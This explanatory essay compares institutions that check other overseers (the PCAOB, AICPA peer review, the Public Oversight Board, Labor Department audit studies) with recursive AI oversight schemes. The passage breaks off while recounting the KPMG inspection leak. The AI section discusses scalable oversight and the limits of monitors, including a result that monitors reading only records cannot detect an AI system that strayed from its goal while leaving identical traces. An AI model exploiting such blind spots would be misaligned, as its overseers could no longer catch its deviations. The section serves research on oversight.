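# Institutions That Oversee Overseers, as Precedents for Recursive AI Oversight

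## The problem of overseeing overseers

An overseer is a person or body whose job is to check the work of others. Audit firms check companies' accounts, accreditors check colleges, and inspectors general check the government departments they belong to. Overseers can fail, sometimes seriously harming the people who relied on them. Legislatures and professions have often responded by appointing a second overseer to check the first, which leaves the problem of deciding who checks the second.

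The accounts of an American public company are subject to several layers of oversight. The company's managers prepare the accounts, and an audit firm examines them and gives an opinion. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the audit firm. Congress created the Board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 as a nonprofit corporation outside the federal government. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, the Board's five members register audit firms, set their standards, inspect them and discipline them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, oversees the Board. The SEC can cancel or reduce the Board's penalties and remove its members, according to PolicyRisk, and has a rule for reviewing and approving the Board's budget (SEC 2006). The President nominates the SEC's commissioners, the Senate confirms them,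 and voters elect the President and the senators.

A first-tier overseer checks the people or firms doing the work, as an audit firm does in this chain. A second-tier overseer checks a first-tier one, as the PCAOB does. Fewer institutions can check overseers at higher tiers. In January 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins recalled saying of PCAOB members' salaries in 2007, when he was a commissioner, "If we do not oversee those, nobody else can" (Jenkins, 2026).

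### The oversight regress

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who shared the 2007 Nobel prize for work on the design of rules and institutions, gave his prize lecture on the problem of overseeing overseers. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) contrasts two ancient views. The Roman poet Juvenal thought it useless to put wives under guard, because nobody could trust the guards. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. If Juvenal is right, the first guards need second guards, the second need third, and so on without end, but the supply of guards is finite. Hurwicz added that, in practice, the capacity for guarding can run out even though one guard may be able to watch several others.

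This is the oversight regress. As an argument it has five premises.

1. Every overseer can fail, through error, idleness or self-interest.
2. A judgment that may be wrong has to stay open to correction.
3. An overseer's failures come to light only when another overseer looks for them.
4. That other overseer has to be a new party, standing above those already in the chain.
5. The new party is an overseer like the rest, so the first premise applies to it as well.

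Together, the five premises imply that every overseer needs another overseer above it. Real chains of oversight are finite, so the last overseer in each goes unchecked. Anyone who accepts all five premises therefore has to conclude that confidence in the lower levels rests on a party nobody has examined.

Glaucon rejects the first premise. Hurwicz rejected it only for people he called intervenors, whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the standing to discourage it in others. He thought that well-functioning societies try to pick their judges and rulers from among them. Even if they do, whoever does the picking has to tell an intervenor from someone who imitates one well, which again requires checking. To end the regress, institutions have mostly accepted the first premise and denied one of the other four.

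### Four ways for a chain to end

A chain can end with someone answerable to the public, which denies the fifth premise. Voters make mistakes, but nobody appointed them to look after another party's interests. Officials work for voters, who bear much of the loss when they choose badly. Hurwicz imagined a law whose enforcers are corrupt, as are the people supervising them. If the supervisors are elected, citizens can vote them out, which gives the supervisors a reason to keep the enforcers honest. He said this requires "merely an aroused public". But the remedy depends heavily on voters caring about the corruption. People voting for a President are thinking about wars and taxes, and three appointed or elected levels separate them from the audit firm, so the quality of audit inspections probably changes few votes.

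The chain can instead close into a circle of equals, which needs no new party, so the fourth premise fails. In Hurwicz's example, guard 1 watches both the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. He wrote that the arrangement succeeds if watching succeeds in producing truthful behavior. Whether it does is very nearly the question in dispute, because the guards might prefer to divide the treasure, and no one else is in a position to report the theft. A circle looks more promising where each member stands to gain by exposing another or to lose by covering for another. Hurwicz's voters are also partly in a circle, since the enforcers at the bottom of his chain police the citizens at the top.

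A finality rule, by contrast, rejects the second premise by letting one decision stand, whether right or wrong. The familiar example is a country's highest court, whose decisions cannot be appealed further. People who defend such a rule need not think the last judges are wiser than the ones below. They can argue that endlessly reopening cases does more harm than leaving an occasional mistake uncorrected. But the rule does not make the last decision more reliable, so a great deal depends on how the last judges were chosen.

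Events can also expose an overseer's error without any further overseer looking for it, contrary to the third premise. A bankruptcy may reveal a bad audit, for example, and a default may reveal a bad credit rating. Congress set up the PCAOB in response to the collapse of companies like Enron, according to *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, an alert from the law firm Parker Poe. No higher auditor had to rule first that Enron's audits were bad. But events expose errors late and unevenly. Investors have already lost their money by the time of a bankruptcy, and a careless audit of a company that prospers may never be noticed. Some overseers also make judgments that no event will ever settle, such as rulings on the meaning of a statute.

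People outside the chain can have a similar effect. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report by the consultancy Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. This came to light only after a university researcher, whom nobody had appointed to check Deloitte, alerted the media.

### Capture, collusion and some common arrangements

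Capture means that an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, with or without bribery. For example, an inspectorate might gradually adopt the inspected firms' view of which rules are reasonable. A single decision seldom proves capture. In September 2026 the PCAOB dropped a requirement for an "external quality control function" from its quality-control standard. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Scales Back Quality Control Standard Following Audit Firm Criticism* describes the provision as especially thorny in the original rulemaking. People who fear capture will see it in the removal of a rule after audit firms' criticism, but an honest regulator would also drop a rule after learning that it cost more than it was worth. The Board says the change reduces the burden on firms without weakening investor protection.

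Collusion is narrower than capture. It is an agreement, often unspoken, in which a supervisor hides what it found in return for some benefit from the supervised. A captured overseer may have made no such agreement and may sincerely believe that it is doing its job. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Adding levels of supervision to such a chain only adds people to pay. The scheme ended when higher judicial officials, none of them elected, set up a sting operation. Hurwicz thought self-interest was enough to explain why they did so, because the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

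Both problems can arise without payment by the checked party, but such payment makes both more likely. Under this arrangement, the organization being checked chooses and pays its examiner, as when a company hires the firm that audits its accounts. In credit ratings, this is usually called "issuer pays". Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish an "external" auditor, who is independent of the organization but works for it under contract, from a "third-party" auditor, such as a regulator or a journalist, whom the organization does not pay. An external auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions it.

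In peer review, one overseer reviews another of the same rank. It is an everyday example of the circle of guards. One accounting firm may examine another's audit work, for instance, and Cen and Alur note that auditors customarily audit one another.

Process review means checking an overseer's rules, staffing and records instead of redoing its judgments. The PCAOB is moving in this direction. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspection program*, its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspections to focus mainly on a firm's system of quality control, with individual audit files used to corroborate how the system operates. He argues that audit quality comes from systems, not isolated engagements. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) recounts an older and more sceptical view from Michael Power's book *The Audit Society*, that financial auditing is a "ritual of verification"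 whose primary function is to produce comfort. A firm with excellent manuals can still approve false accounts, and a reviewer who reads only the manuals will miss this.

### Recursive AI oversight

Developers shape an AI model partly by having people or programs judge its answers, then training it to produce more of the kind that scored well. This works as long as the judge can tell a good answer from a bad one. That becomes hard when a model is being trained to determine, from hundreds of pages of records, which laws a company has broken, an example from *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026). Recursive AI oversight uses AI systems to help with such judging, then oversees those systems in the same way. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists proposals that split a hard evaluation into simpler ones that people can supervise. In others, two models argue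 opposite sides before a judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study a nested form, in which a weaker model that people trust oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger model. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. It is still mainly a research topic, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

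These schemes face the regress because the helper is the same sort of thing as the system it checks. Hurwicz counted devices such as parking-lot spikes, which slash the tires of anyone leaving by the wrong exit, as enforcement that needs no human guardian. A fixed test that compares a program's output with a known answer comes close to that. But a language model that judges another model's work is itself a guardian, and whatever made people doubt the model being checked is also a reason to doubt the one checking it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* raises this objection to debate between models, which assumes that one of the debaters is truthful, even though oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models deserves trust.

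*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states the regress as a theorem about a tower of AI systems in which each supervises the one below. A supervisor much simpler than the system it audits can inspect only part of that system's behavior and can miss violations in the rest. A supervisor powerful enough to avoid this is as hard to certify as the system it audits. The top system in any finite tower is therefore uncertified, and every certificate issued lower down depends on it. The result, from a single-author preprint, covers only infallible certification, by algorithm, that systems able to rewrite themselves will stay safe. No human institution offers that kind of guarantee. The PCAOB, for example, does not guarantee that an audit firm will never approve false accounts, but its inspections are still of some use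 to investors. The theorem leaves open whether a chain of fallible AI checkers could be good enough.

### Five questions for every case

Chains of oversight can be compared by asking the same questions about each overseer, starting with who chooses it and who pays it. These can be different parties. Public companies and broker-dealers fund the PCAOB through a fee, which the SEC set at $306 million for 2026 against a budget of $362 million, as CFO Dive reports, but the SEC appoints the Board's members. An audit firm that dislikes its inspectors cannot switch to more lenient ones, as a company can with its auditor.

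Oversight is also limited by what the overseer can see. Li and colleagues prove that if two runs of an AI system leave identical records, a monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, even if the system kept to its goal in one and strayed from it in the other. The monitor is then wrong about one of them, and adding more monitors that read the same record does not change this. They give the example of a bibliography entry whose author, title, journal and year all look right although the paper does not exist, which only a search of the literature can settle. Extra levels of oversight can still help, since a second reader may well catch a slip on the page that the first one overlooked. But to catch errors that leave no trace on the page, an overseer needs information from elsewhere, and it often depends on the overseen to supply it. Mökander notes that safety auditors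 struggle to get evidence for this reason.

How much an overseer's checks reveal depends on how it samples as well as how diligent it is. Logothetis, in the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment*, contrasted his planned inspections with "simply reviewing a non-statistical sample of completed audits". Such a sample can turn up bad audits, but it gives no sound estimate of how common they are. An alternative is the back-check, in which someone independently repeats a sample of the overseer's own measurements or judgments. This costs more than reading a procedures manual but gives better evidence of whether the overseer was right.

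The fourth question is who can dismiss the overseer, and on what grounds. Under for-cause removal, an official can be removed only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. The U.S. Code lists such reasons for members of the PCAOB, including willful abuse of authority and unjustified failure to enforce the rules, though a 2010 Supreme Court decision changed their effect. Parker Poe reported that the SEC had removed four of the five members by February 2026. Easy dismissal keeps an overseer answerable to whoever can dismiss it, and for the same reason exposes it to that party's wishes.

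The last question is how the overseer's errors come to light. It matters whether discovery depends on someone inside the chain, how long it takes, and whether the person who notices can make anyone act. Li and colleagues cite a finding that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 referred to a work that does not exist. Someone had to compare the references with the literature to get that figure, because reading the papers more carefully would not have produced it.

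## Peer review among accounting firms

For 25 years before Congress created the PCAOB, audit firms in the United States largely checked one another. The arrangement began in 1977, after the Penn Central railroad had gone bankrupt and companies had hidden foreign bribes from their auditors, and while Senator Lee Metcalf was holding hearings on whether the federal government should regulate accountants. The profession's trade association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), offered self-regulation as an alternative to a new law. It set up an SEC Practice Section for firms that audited public companies, and each member had to be reviewed by other accountants every three years. A Public Oversight Board oversaw the Section. The Board was formally independent, but the firms funded it through the Section. Charles Bowsher, the Board's last chairman, gave this history to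 a Senate committee in March 2002.

Membership was voluntary at first. In 1988 the AICPA's members voted to extend peer review to firms doing audit and accounting work more generally, as Voynich recounts in *Chair's corner*. John Burton, the SEC's chief accountant when the reforms took shape, had warned Congress in 1978 that people would probably see peer review as "mutual back scratching". He also doubted that a part-time board could replace statutory regulation.

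### How a review worked

According to *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005), a firm due for review could ask the AICPA to appoint a team, go to a private association of accounting firms, or pick another audit firm itself. Firms picked their own reviewer in 914 of the 1,001 reviews that Hilary and Lennox collected. The reviewed firm therefore usually chose and paid its examiner, much as an audited company pays its auditor. The AICPA banned two firms from reviewing each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no breaches. The ban kept two firms from trading favors directly, but it would have allowed three firms to review one another in a ring.

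The review team then checked whether the firm's quality control system was well designed and whether the firm followed it, looking at matters such as auditors' independence from their clients, staff training and the conduct of audits. Team members interviewed staff and, for a sample of audits, read the working papers in which the auditors had recorded what they tested. They did not repeat the audits. Critics said that a firm could hide its faults by tidying its paperwork and coaching its staff. The team also could not review any audit that was in litigation or under investigation, which excluded some of the audits most likely to have failed.

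At the end of the review, the team gave the whole firm one opinion, however many offices it had. A "clean" opinion meant that the reviewers had found no significant weakness, where "significant" meant more than a remote chance that the firm had departed from auditing standards. If the weaknesses were significant but not serious, the team listed them in an opinion that was still "unmodified". Serious weaknesses led to a "modified" opinion and very serious ones to an "adverse" opinion. In one adverse case, five of the six audits that the reviewers sampled were substandard.

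The AICPA published the opinion, and the firm had to send the AICPA a letter explaining how it would correct any weaknesses. A firm that thought the review unfair could use the letter to object. Hilary and Lennox read all the letters for their sample and found no objections, so they infer that the reported weaknesses were real. That inference seems right, but the letters are no evidence about weaknesses that reviewers missed or chose to leave out, since no firm would complain about those.

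### PricewaterhouseCoopers and Arthur Andersen

Auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit. In the late 1990s regulators found that accountants in the Tampa office of Coopers & Lybrand had held securities of 44 of the firm's audit clients. PricewaterhouseCoopers, formed when Coopers & Lybrand merged with Price Waterhouse in 1998, called the Tampa violations "aberrant". The SEC ordered a wider review in a January 1999 settlement, according to CNNfn's *SEC hits Pricewaterhouse* (2000). Jess Fardella, a New York lawyer, led the review, which found more than 8,000 violations over two years. The Los Angeles Times article *Probe of Leading Accounting Firm Finds Ethical Lapses* reports that they involved 1,885 people, including 1,301 of the firm's 2,698 partners.

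These numbers make the firm look worse than it probably was. About half of the violations related to the merger, according to the magazine CFO, which also reported that none had compromised an audit. *Critical of Special Report* (2000), a letter in the Journal of Accountancy defending PwC, pointed out that the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, had described the vast majority of the violations as minor and inadvertent.

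Even if every violation was innocent, though, the case reflects fairly badly on peer review. Peer reviewers had to assess independence, among other things, yet the problem came to light because a regulator investigated one office and then made the firm look at the rest. Process review can show that a firm has a policy on share ownership, but not what its partners own. Fardella's review checked whether individual partners and staff complied. In Hilary and Lennox's sample, only 56 of the 1,125 weaknesses that peer reviewers reported concerned independence, integrity or objectivity.

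Deloitte & Touche reviewed 240 audits by Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, for the year to August 31, 2001. It found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards, according to Andersen's account in the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December, before Deloitte had reported. Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001) reported that Andersen's chief executive, Joe Berardino, supported extending the review to other offices, including the one in Houston, where Enron was based. Deloitte extended the review and still gave an unmodified opinion. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) says Deloitte criticized some of the firm's documentation, its communications with clients' audit committees and the letters in which clients' managers vouch for their accounts.

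Deloitte's opinion could have been correct, because a firm with sound controls can still get one audit disastrously wrong. The rule against examining audits under investigation probably kept the reviewers away from Enron's. But if the opinion could be correct despite the Enron audit, investors could not take much comfort from it.

There is also some evidence that peer reviews were lenient in general. Levitt had commissioned an SEC staff report on peer reviews of the Big Five, the five largest audit firms. According to a Wall Street Journal story summarized by CNN Money (2002), the report identified what the staff considered major mistakes, which were often ignored in the final assessments. This is a second-hand account of a staff view, but it fits what happened with Andersen, where the reviewers noted faults and the grade stayed the same.

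### The end of the Public Oversight Board

The Board was supposed to catch problems like these. After the PwC report, the SEC asked the Board to conduct its own investigation, but the Board never completed its reviews of auditor independence. In March 2002 it urged the SEC to name an independent person to carry them out. Bowsher told the Senate that the SEC Practice Section had in the past cut off the Board's funding to restrict its activities. When the Board obtained a new charter in 2001, the AICPA and the Section insisted on capping its funding, initially at $5.2 million (Public Oversight Board, 2002), though the charter allowed for additional money if needed. The firms could not easily dictate the Board's conclusions, but their control over its funding let them limit how much it could investigate.

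The profession's disciplinary system was weak too. It could not compel testimony, and it postponed cases during any litigation, often for years. Its investigators did not normally see the working papers for the audit they were investigating.

On January 17, 2002, the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, outlined a plan for a new body to oversee auditors. According to GAO (2002), the audit office of Congress, the Board complained that the SEC had worked this out with the AICPA and the Big Five without consulting it. On January 20, the Board's members voted unanimously to dissolve it, and it closed on May 1. Bowsher (2002) informed Pitt of the vote by letter. He said the plan had made the Board a "lame duck", and that if it carried on, the public would wrongly think that someone was overseeing the profession and that the Board approved of Pitt's proposal. He compared the decision to an auditor's resignation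 over a fundamental disagreement with a client.

The comparison is apt because resigning was about the only sanction the Board could impose without anyone's cooperation, and it could work only once. The members also resigned only when the Board's replacement was already on the way, so they gave up less than they would have by resigning when the Section cut off their funding.

The successor body that Bowsher proposed would have been much harder to pressure. He wanted Congress to create an institute independent of the firms. The heads of the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury would initially choose its seven members, and only a two-thirds vote of the institute's own board could remove one. Congress instead created the PCAOB, whose members the SEC can remove.

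### Whether the grades carried information

Scandals are a poor way to judge a system that produced hundreds of reviews a year, because newspapers don't cover the reviews that were right. Hilary and Lennox tried a more systematic test. They reasoned that companies choosing an auditor would ignore worthless opinions, but that if the opinions were informative, firms with good ones should gain clients and firms with bad ones should lose them.

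Their sample was 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003, one for each audit firm. They left out Andersen, whose review finished as the Enron scandal was unfolding. For each firm, they counted the public-company clients it won and lost when companies dismissed their auditors in the 12 months after its review opinion came out. They divided the net change by the firm's number of public clients to get a percentage, adding one to the divisor because about a third of the firms had no public clients.

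| Opinion | Firms | Average net change in clients |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses listed | 507 | −0.3% |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% |

Most firms had no net change in clients, and the bottom row covers 41 firms, of which 12 had a net loss and 2 had a net gain. The pattern still held when Hilary and Lennox controlled for firm size, pending lawsuits and earlier changes in clients.

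Two further results count against the possibility that clients were leaving firms they already knew to be bad and that the opinion merely confirmed it. Opinions had no significant association with client changes in the 12 months before they came out. Clients also reacted to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, such as poor internal monitoring, but not to those they could have spotted in the published accounts.

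This shows that clients believed the opinions, but not necessarily that the opinions were accurate. The best evidence of accuracy is a comparison with the SEC's enforcement releases about misleading accounts. Thirty-three firms had clients that were the subject of a release, and firms with clean opinions were less likely to be among them. Hilary and Lennox acknowledge that the SEC may have used the opinions to decide whom to investigate, which would make the agreement partly circular. There is also some support for the opinions' accuracy in Lennox and Pittman (2010), which found that the PCAOB used peer review reports to pick out weaker firms for its first round of inspections.

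Hilary and Lennox also found that reviewers gave less favorable opinions to firms they competed with, meaning that both were national firms or that their offices lay within 50 miles of each other. They interpret this to mean that reviewers were less likely to disclose problems at firms that were not their rivals. Spite between rivals could also explain the result, but the absence of any objections in the letters favors their interpretation. Peer review seems to work better when the reviewers are rivals of the firms they review. Under the AICPA's rules, however, a firm that wanted an easy review could choose a reviewer from farther away.

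I would take from this that the opinions were decent at ranking firms and much less good at raising an alarm.

Only 41 of the 1,001 firms received a modified or adverse opinion, and seven were national firms, so the test provides little evidence about reviews like Deloitte's of Andersen.

### Peer review today

PCAOB inspections replaced peer review for audits of public companies, but peer review still covers other audits, including those of private companies and pension plans. All 50 states require firms that do these audits to undergo peer review, and the AICPA's staff estimate that about 21,000 firms are subject to it, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Audit Quality Study* (2023). In New York, for example, firms must be reviewed every three years to renew their registration, and the legislature ended an exemption for small firms in 2017 (New York State Education Department,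 2026). The grades are now "pass", "pass with deficiencies" and "fail".

The Department of Labor has an interest in this because federal law requires most benefit plans with more than 100 participants to have an audit. Every several years, the Department draws a random sample of these audits, obtains the working papers and re-evaluates the work. This comes close to a back-check on the auditors. Because the Department also looks up each firm's latest peer review, the process is also a check on the peer reviewers.

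The Department's 2015 study, *Assessing the Quality of Employee Benefit Plan Audits*, examined 400 audits by 232 firms (NASBA, *Enforcement Newsletter*, 2015) and estimated that 39% of all plan audits had major deficiencies. The 2023 study examined 307 audits by 222 firms and estimated the rate at 30%. Both estimates are weighted to represent all plan audits. In the 2023 study, the rate was 70% for firms that audited only one or two plans and 17% for those that audited 100 or more.

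Most of the deficient audits came from firms with clean peer reviews: 194 of 234 in the first study and 96 of 105 in the second. The Department concludes that peer review is "still ineffective" at identifying deficient plan audits. The 91% in the second study overstates the problem, because nearly every firm passes. Firms with a pass had done 295 of the 307 audits, and about a third of those were deficient. Firms that passed with deficiencies had done ten, of which seven were deficient, and no firm in the sample had failed. The lower grade may have been informative, but ten audits are very few, and six of the ten came from firms with five or fewer plan clients, where bad audits were common anyway.

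The AICPA replies that a peer review assesses a firm's whole practice, and that one poor audit in a minor line of business may not justify a lower grade. Reviewers must examine at least one benefit-plan audit if the firm does any, but they report its faults privately to the firm's leaders. It is therefore unclear how often reviewers missed bad work and how often they found it but left it out of the public report. Either way, the public report does not warn someone choosing an auditor for a pension plan. The Department wants the AICPA to disclose when reviewers find deficient plan audits, and to require a separate review of a sample of them.

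It cannot impose either change, and it cannot punish the auditors directly. Between the two studies, it referred 258 cases to state licensing boards and 178 to the AICPA's ethics division.

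## How the PCAOB inspects audit firms

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an audit firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a public company, and it no longer chooses who reviews its audits. Congress also tried to limit the profession's influence over the Board. The part of the U.S. Code that begins with *Commission rules and enforcement* requires exactly two of the five members to be current or former certified public accountants, so accountants cannot form a majority. All five must work full time, and none may take money from an accounting firm apart from a fixed pension.

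*Inspections of registered public accounting firms*, also in the U.S. Code, requires the PCAOB to inspect a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. More than 1,600 firms have registered with the PCAOB, according to its *Investor Bulletin* (2025). In 2024, inspectors visited 171 firms that audit public companies and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

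This schedule sends inspectors least often to some of the firms with the worst results. PCAOB staff expected to report serious deficiencies in 61% of the audits they reviewed in 2024 at firms that are inspected every three years and are outside the global accounting networks. The rate was 20% at the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC). But the Big Four's audit clients make up about 80% of the value of the shares listed on U.S. exchanges. The schedule therefore focuses inspections on the firms whose clients hold the most investor money, and a weak small firm may go three years without an inspection.

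### From selection to draft report

The PCAOB begins an inspection by choosing which audits to review. Inspectors choose some for risk and others at random, according to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*. An audit is risky if the company's accounts seem more likely than usual to contain a material misstatement, an error large enough to matter to investors. A separate "target team" picks a few more audits to study a current topic, such as audit work that firms send to offshore service centers. The inspected firm has no say in these choices. The Act also lets inspectors choose audits that are in litigation, which peer reviewers could not examine.

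Inspectors then choose which parts of each audit to examine. They favor areas that are complex, large or often badly audited, and revenue is the usual choice. In 2025 they looked at revenue in 49 of the 64 PwC audits they reviewed, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026). For each area, they read the auditors' working papers and interview the people who did the work. They do not repeat the audit, and they have no direct access to the company's managers or its books. So they can usually judge whether the auditors did enough to justify their opinion, but not whether the accounts were true.

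If something looks wrong, the inspectors discuss it with the firm and may read more of the file. If they are still concerned, they send the firm a "comment form", and the firm can reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether the matter belongs in its inspection report. The firm can respond to a draft of the report, and if it still disagrees with the final version, it can ask the SEC to review the finding before publication.

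These stages, all of them private, give a firm several chances to correct an inspector's mistakes, but also to wear down an inspector who is right. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, speculates in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that such challenges may help explain a sharp fall in the Big Four's deficiency rates in 2025.

### Public findings and secret ones

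Part I.A of the inspection report covers the most serious findings about individual audits. An audit appears there if the PCAOB believes the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The opinion may concern the company's accounts or its internal controls, which are its procedures for keeping the accounts accurate. Part I.B covers other breaches of auditing rules, and Part I.C covers apparent breaches of independence rules.

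One of the Part I.A findings from 2025 concerns PwC's first audit of an industrial company that the PCAOB calls "Issuer A". The company had issued convertible debt, which lenders can exchange for shares, and had listed it as a long-term liability in violation of accounting rules. The distinction matters because a company with large debts due soon may have trouble paying them. PwC had not tested any control over the classification and did not notice the mistake. The company later re-examined the debt for reasons unrelated to the inspection and restated its accounts.

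The PCAOB identifies companies in its inspection reports only by a letter and usually an industry, so a shareholder generally cannot tell from a report whether their own company's auditors fell short.

Criticisms of a firm's system of quality control go in Part II of the inspection report, which is secret at first. If the firm fixes the problems to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months, the Act forbids the PCAOB to publish the criticisms. Otherwise, the PCAOB publishes them. During those 12 months, the firm can submit drafts of its response, and the staff comment on them. According to the PCAOB staff, the Board ruled on the remedies for 101 inspection reports in 2024 and found at least one remedy unsatisfactory in about 34% of cases. On September 1, 2026, the PCAOB released previously secret parts of two reports because of unsatisfactory remedies (PCAOB, 2026).

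The case for secrecy is that a firm has more reason to cooperate if cooperation spares it embarrassment. The disadvantage is that companies choosing an auditor must wait a year to learn of a serious weakness and may never learn of it. They would probably use the information if they had it, as clients did with published peer reviews. Congress gave up some of the pressure clients would have put on firms in exchange for quicker repairs. It is hard to say whether this was a good trade without knowing what firms would have done under full publicity.

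Most findings about individual audits in an inspection report serve as criticism that the firm has to answer. A finding is not a punishment, and the PCAOB says it is not a ruling on whether the firm has done something punishable. When discipline may be warranted, inspectors can refer the matter to the PCAOB's enforcement division, which investigates separately, or to the SEC and other authorities.

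### What 64 audits can show

In 2025 PwC told inspectors about possible breaches of the independence rules involving 71 clients, which the PCAOB estimates at about 4% of the firm's public-company audits. That implies roughly 1,800 audits, and inspectors reviewed parts of 64 of them.

A sample of this size can give inspectors a good chance of detecting that something is wrong. Suppose that 5% of a firm's audits are defective and that inspectors draw 64 at random. The chance that all 64 are sound is 0.95^64, or about 4%. Inspectors would therefore find at least one defective audit about 96% of the time, assuming they recognize every defective audit they read. If they recognized only half of them, the figure would fall to about 80%.

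The same sample is a much worse measure of how often audits are deficient. Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 10 of 64 PwC audits (16%) in 2024 and 6 of 64 (9%) in 2025. If both samples had been random, the 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates reasonably compatible with each result, would be roughly 9% to 26% for 2024 and 4% to 19% for 2025. PwC may well have improved, but if its true rate had been 12.5% in both years, two random samples would differ by at least this much about a third of the time.

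In each year, inspectors chose 48 audits for risk, 12 at random and 4 for the target team. Choosing risky audits probably makes the measured deficiency rate higher than the rate for the whole firm. Reading only parts of each audit lowers the measured rate, because inspectors miss faults in the parts they do not read. The published figures are not enough to determine which effect is larger, so neither 16% nor 9% is an estimate of the share of all PwC's audits that were deficient. The PCAOB warns that its selection is not representative, and that its results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms.

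The 12 random audits avoid the first problem, but inspectors can't learn much about a single firm from so few. If 5% of the firm's audits were defective, a random sample of 12 would include at least one defective audit only 46% of the time.

Randomly chosen audits are more useful when combined across firms, because comparing them with audits chosen for risk tests how well inspectors judge risk. In 2023, 40% of the audits chosen for risk had Part I.A deficiencies, against 39% of those chosen at random. For 2024, PCAOB staff expected rates of 37% and 19%, a much wider gap, as one would hope. But that would mean the random rate had roughly halved in a year, and because inspectors choose fairly few audits at random, some of the drop could be luck.

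Sampling also affects auditors before any inspection, because a team that does not know whether inspectors will choose its audit has some reason to do the work as if they will. Reviewing 64 audits might therefore improve far more than 64. If inspectors read only the difficult parts of each audit, auditors could safely neglect the routine ones, so inspectors sometimes choose areas they have not often looked at before. In 2024 they found deficiencies in 10% of these areas.

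### Reviewing the firm's own system

Inspectors, who are limited in number, can also accomplish more by reviewing a firm's processes. A flaw in a firm's training or audit manual can affect every audit the firm does, so correcting it may achieve more than correcting one audit file.

The inspectors look at how a firm decides which clients to accept, how it supervises work done by affiliates abroad, and what its leaders tell staff about audit quality. They also ask whether the firm promotes and pays its partners for doing good audits or for bringing in business, and they may read a sample of partners' personnel files to check. These files are more revealing than the firm's promotion policy, because it is harder for a firm to hide which partners it rewarded than to write that quality comes first.

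When inspectors find similar deficiencies in several audits, they consider how serious and frequent the deficiencies are, and whether the firm's methods or guidance might have caused them. A mistake repeated in six offices is more likely to come from the firm's manual than a mistake in one audit is, since that could be the fault of one careless team.

Firms also inspect their own audits, and PCAOB inspectors may compare their results with the firm's for the same audit work, which serves as a check on the firm's internal inspectors. If the internal inspectors found the same faults as the PCAOB, there is some reason to trust their findings on audits the PCAOB did not inspect. If they missed those faults, the firm's internal pass rate is very weak evidence of audit quality, however many audits it covers.

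Process review still depends heavily on what firms disclose. In 2025, the PCAOB's inspectors identified three apparent breaches of the independence rules at PwC. Through its own monitoring, PwC had found 132 over a 12-month period and reported them to the inspectors. Seventy-four involved investments in audit clients, the kind of violation that had embarrassed the firm in 2000. PwC said it had evaluated the breaches in audits it led and that none had impaired its objectivity.

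A firm that reports 132 breaches is not necessarily worse than one that reports 20. As the PCAOB notes, a high number may come from a large firm or from good monitoring. Punishing firms for high numbers would also give them a reason to look less hard for breaches. But a regulator that accepts the numbers without penalty needs another way to tell an honest firm from one that isn't looking, and three breaches found by inspectors are little evidence.

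### The KPMG leak

Inspections are much less informative if a firm knows which audits the inspectors will choose. Between 2015 and 2017, senior people at KPMG obtained this information from the PCAOB.

After several years of poor inspection results, KPMG hired people who knew how inspections worked, including Brian Sweet, who came from the PCAOB in 2015. *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes his first week. Over lunch on the first day, KPMG executives pressed him about the PCAOB's plans. On the second day, by his account, a senior executive told him to remember where his paycheck came from. On the fourth, he told his new boss, Thomas Whittle, that he knew which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year and had brought documents with him. Sweet testified that Whittle came to his office that evening and asked for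 the list.

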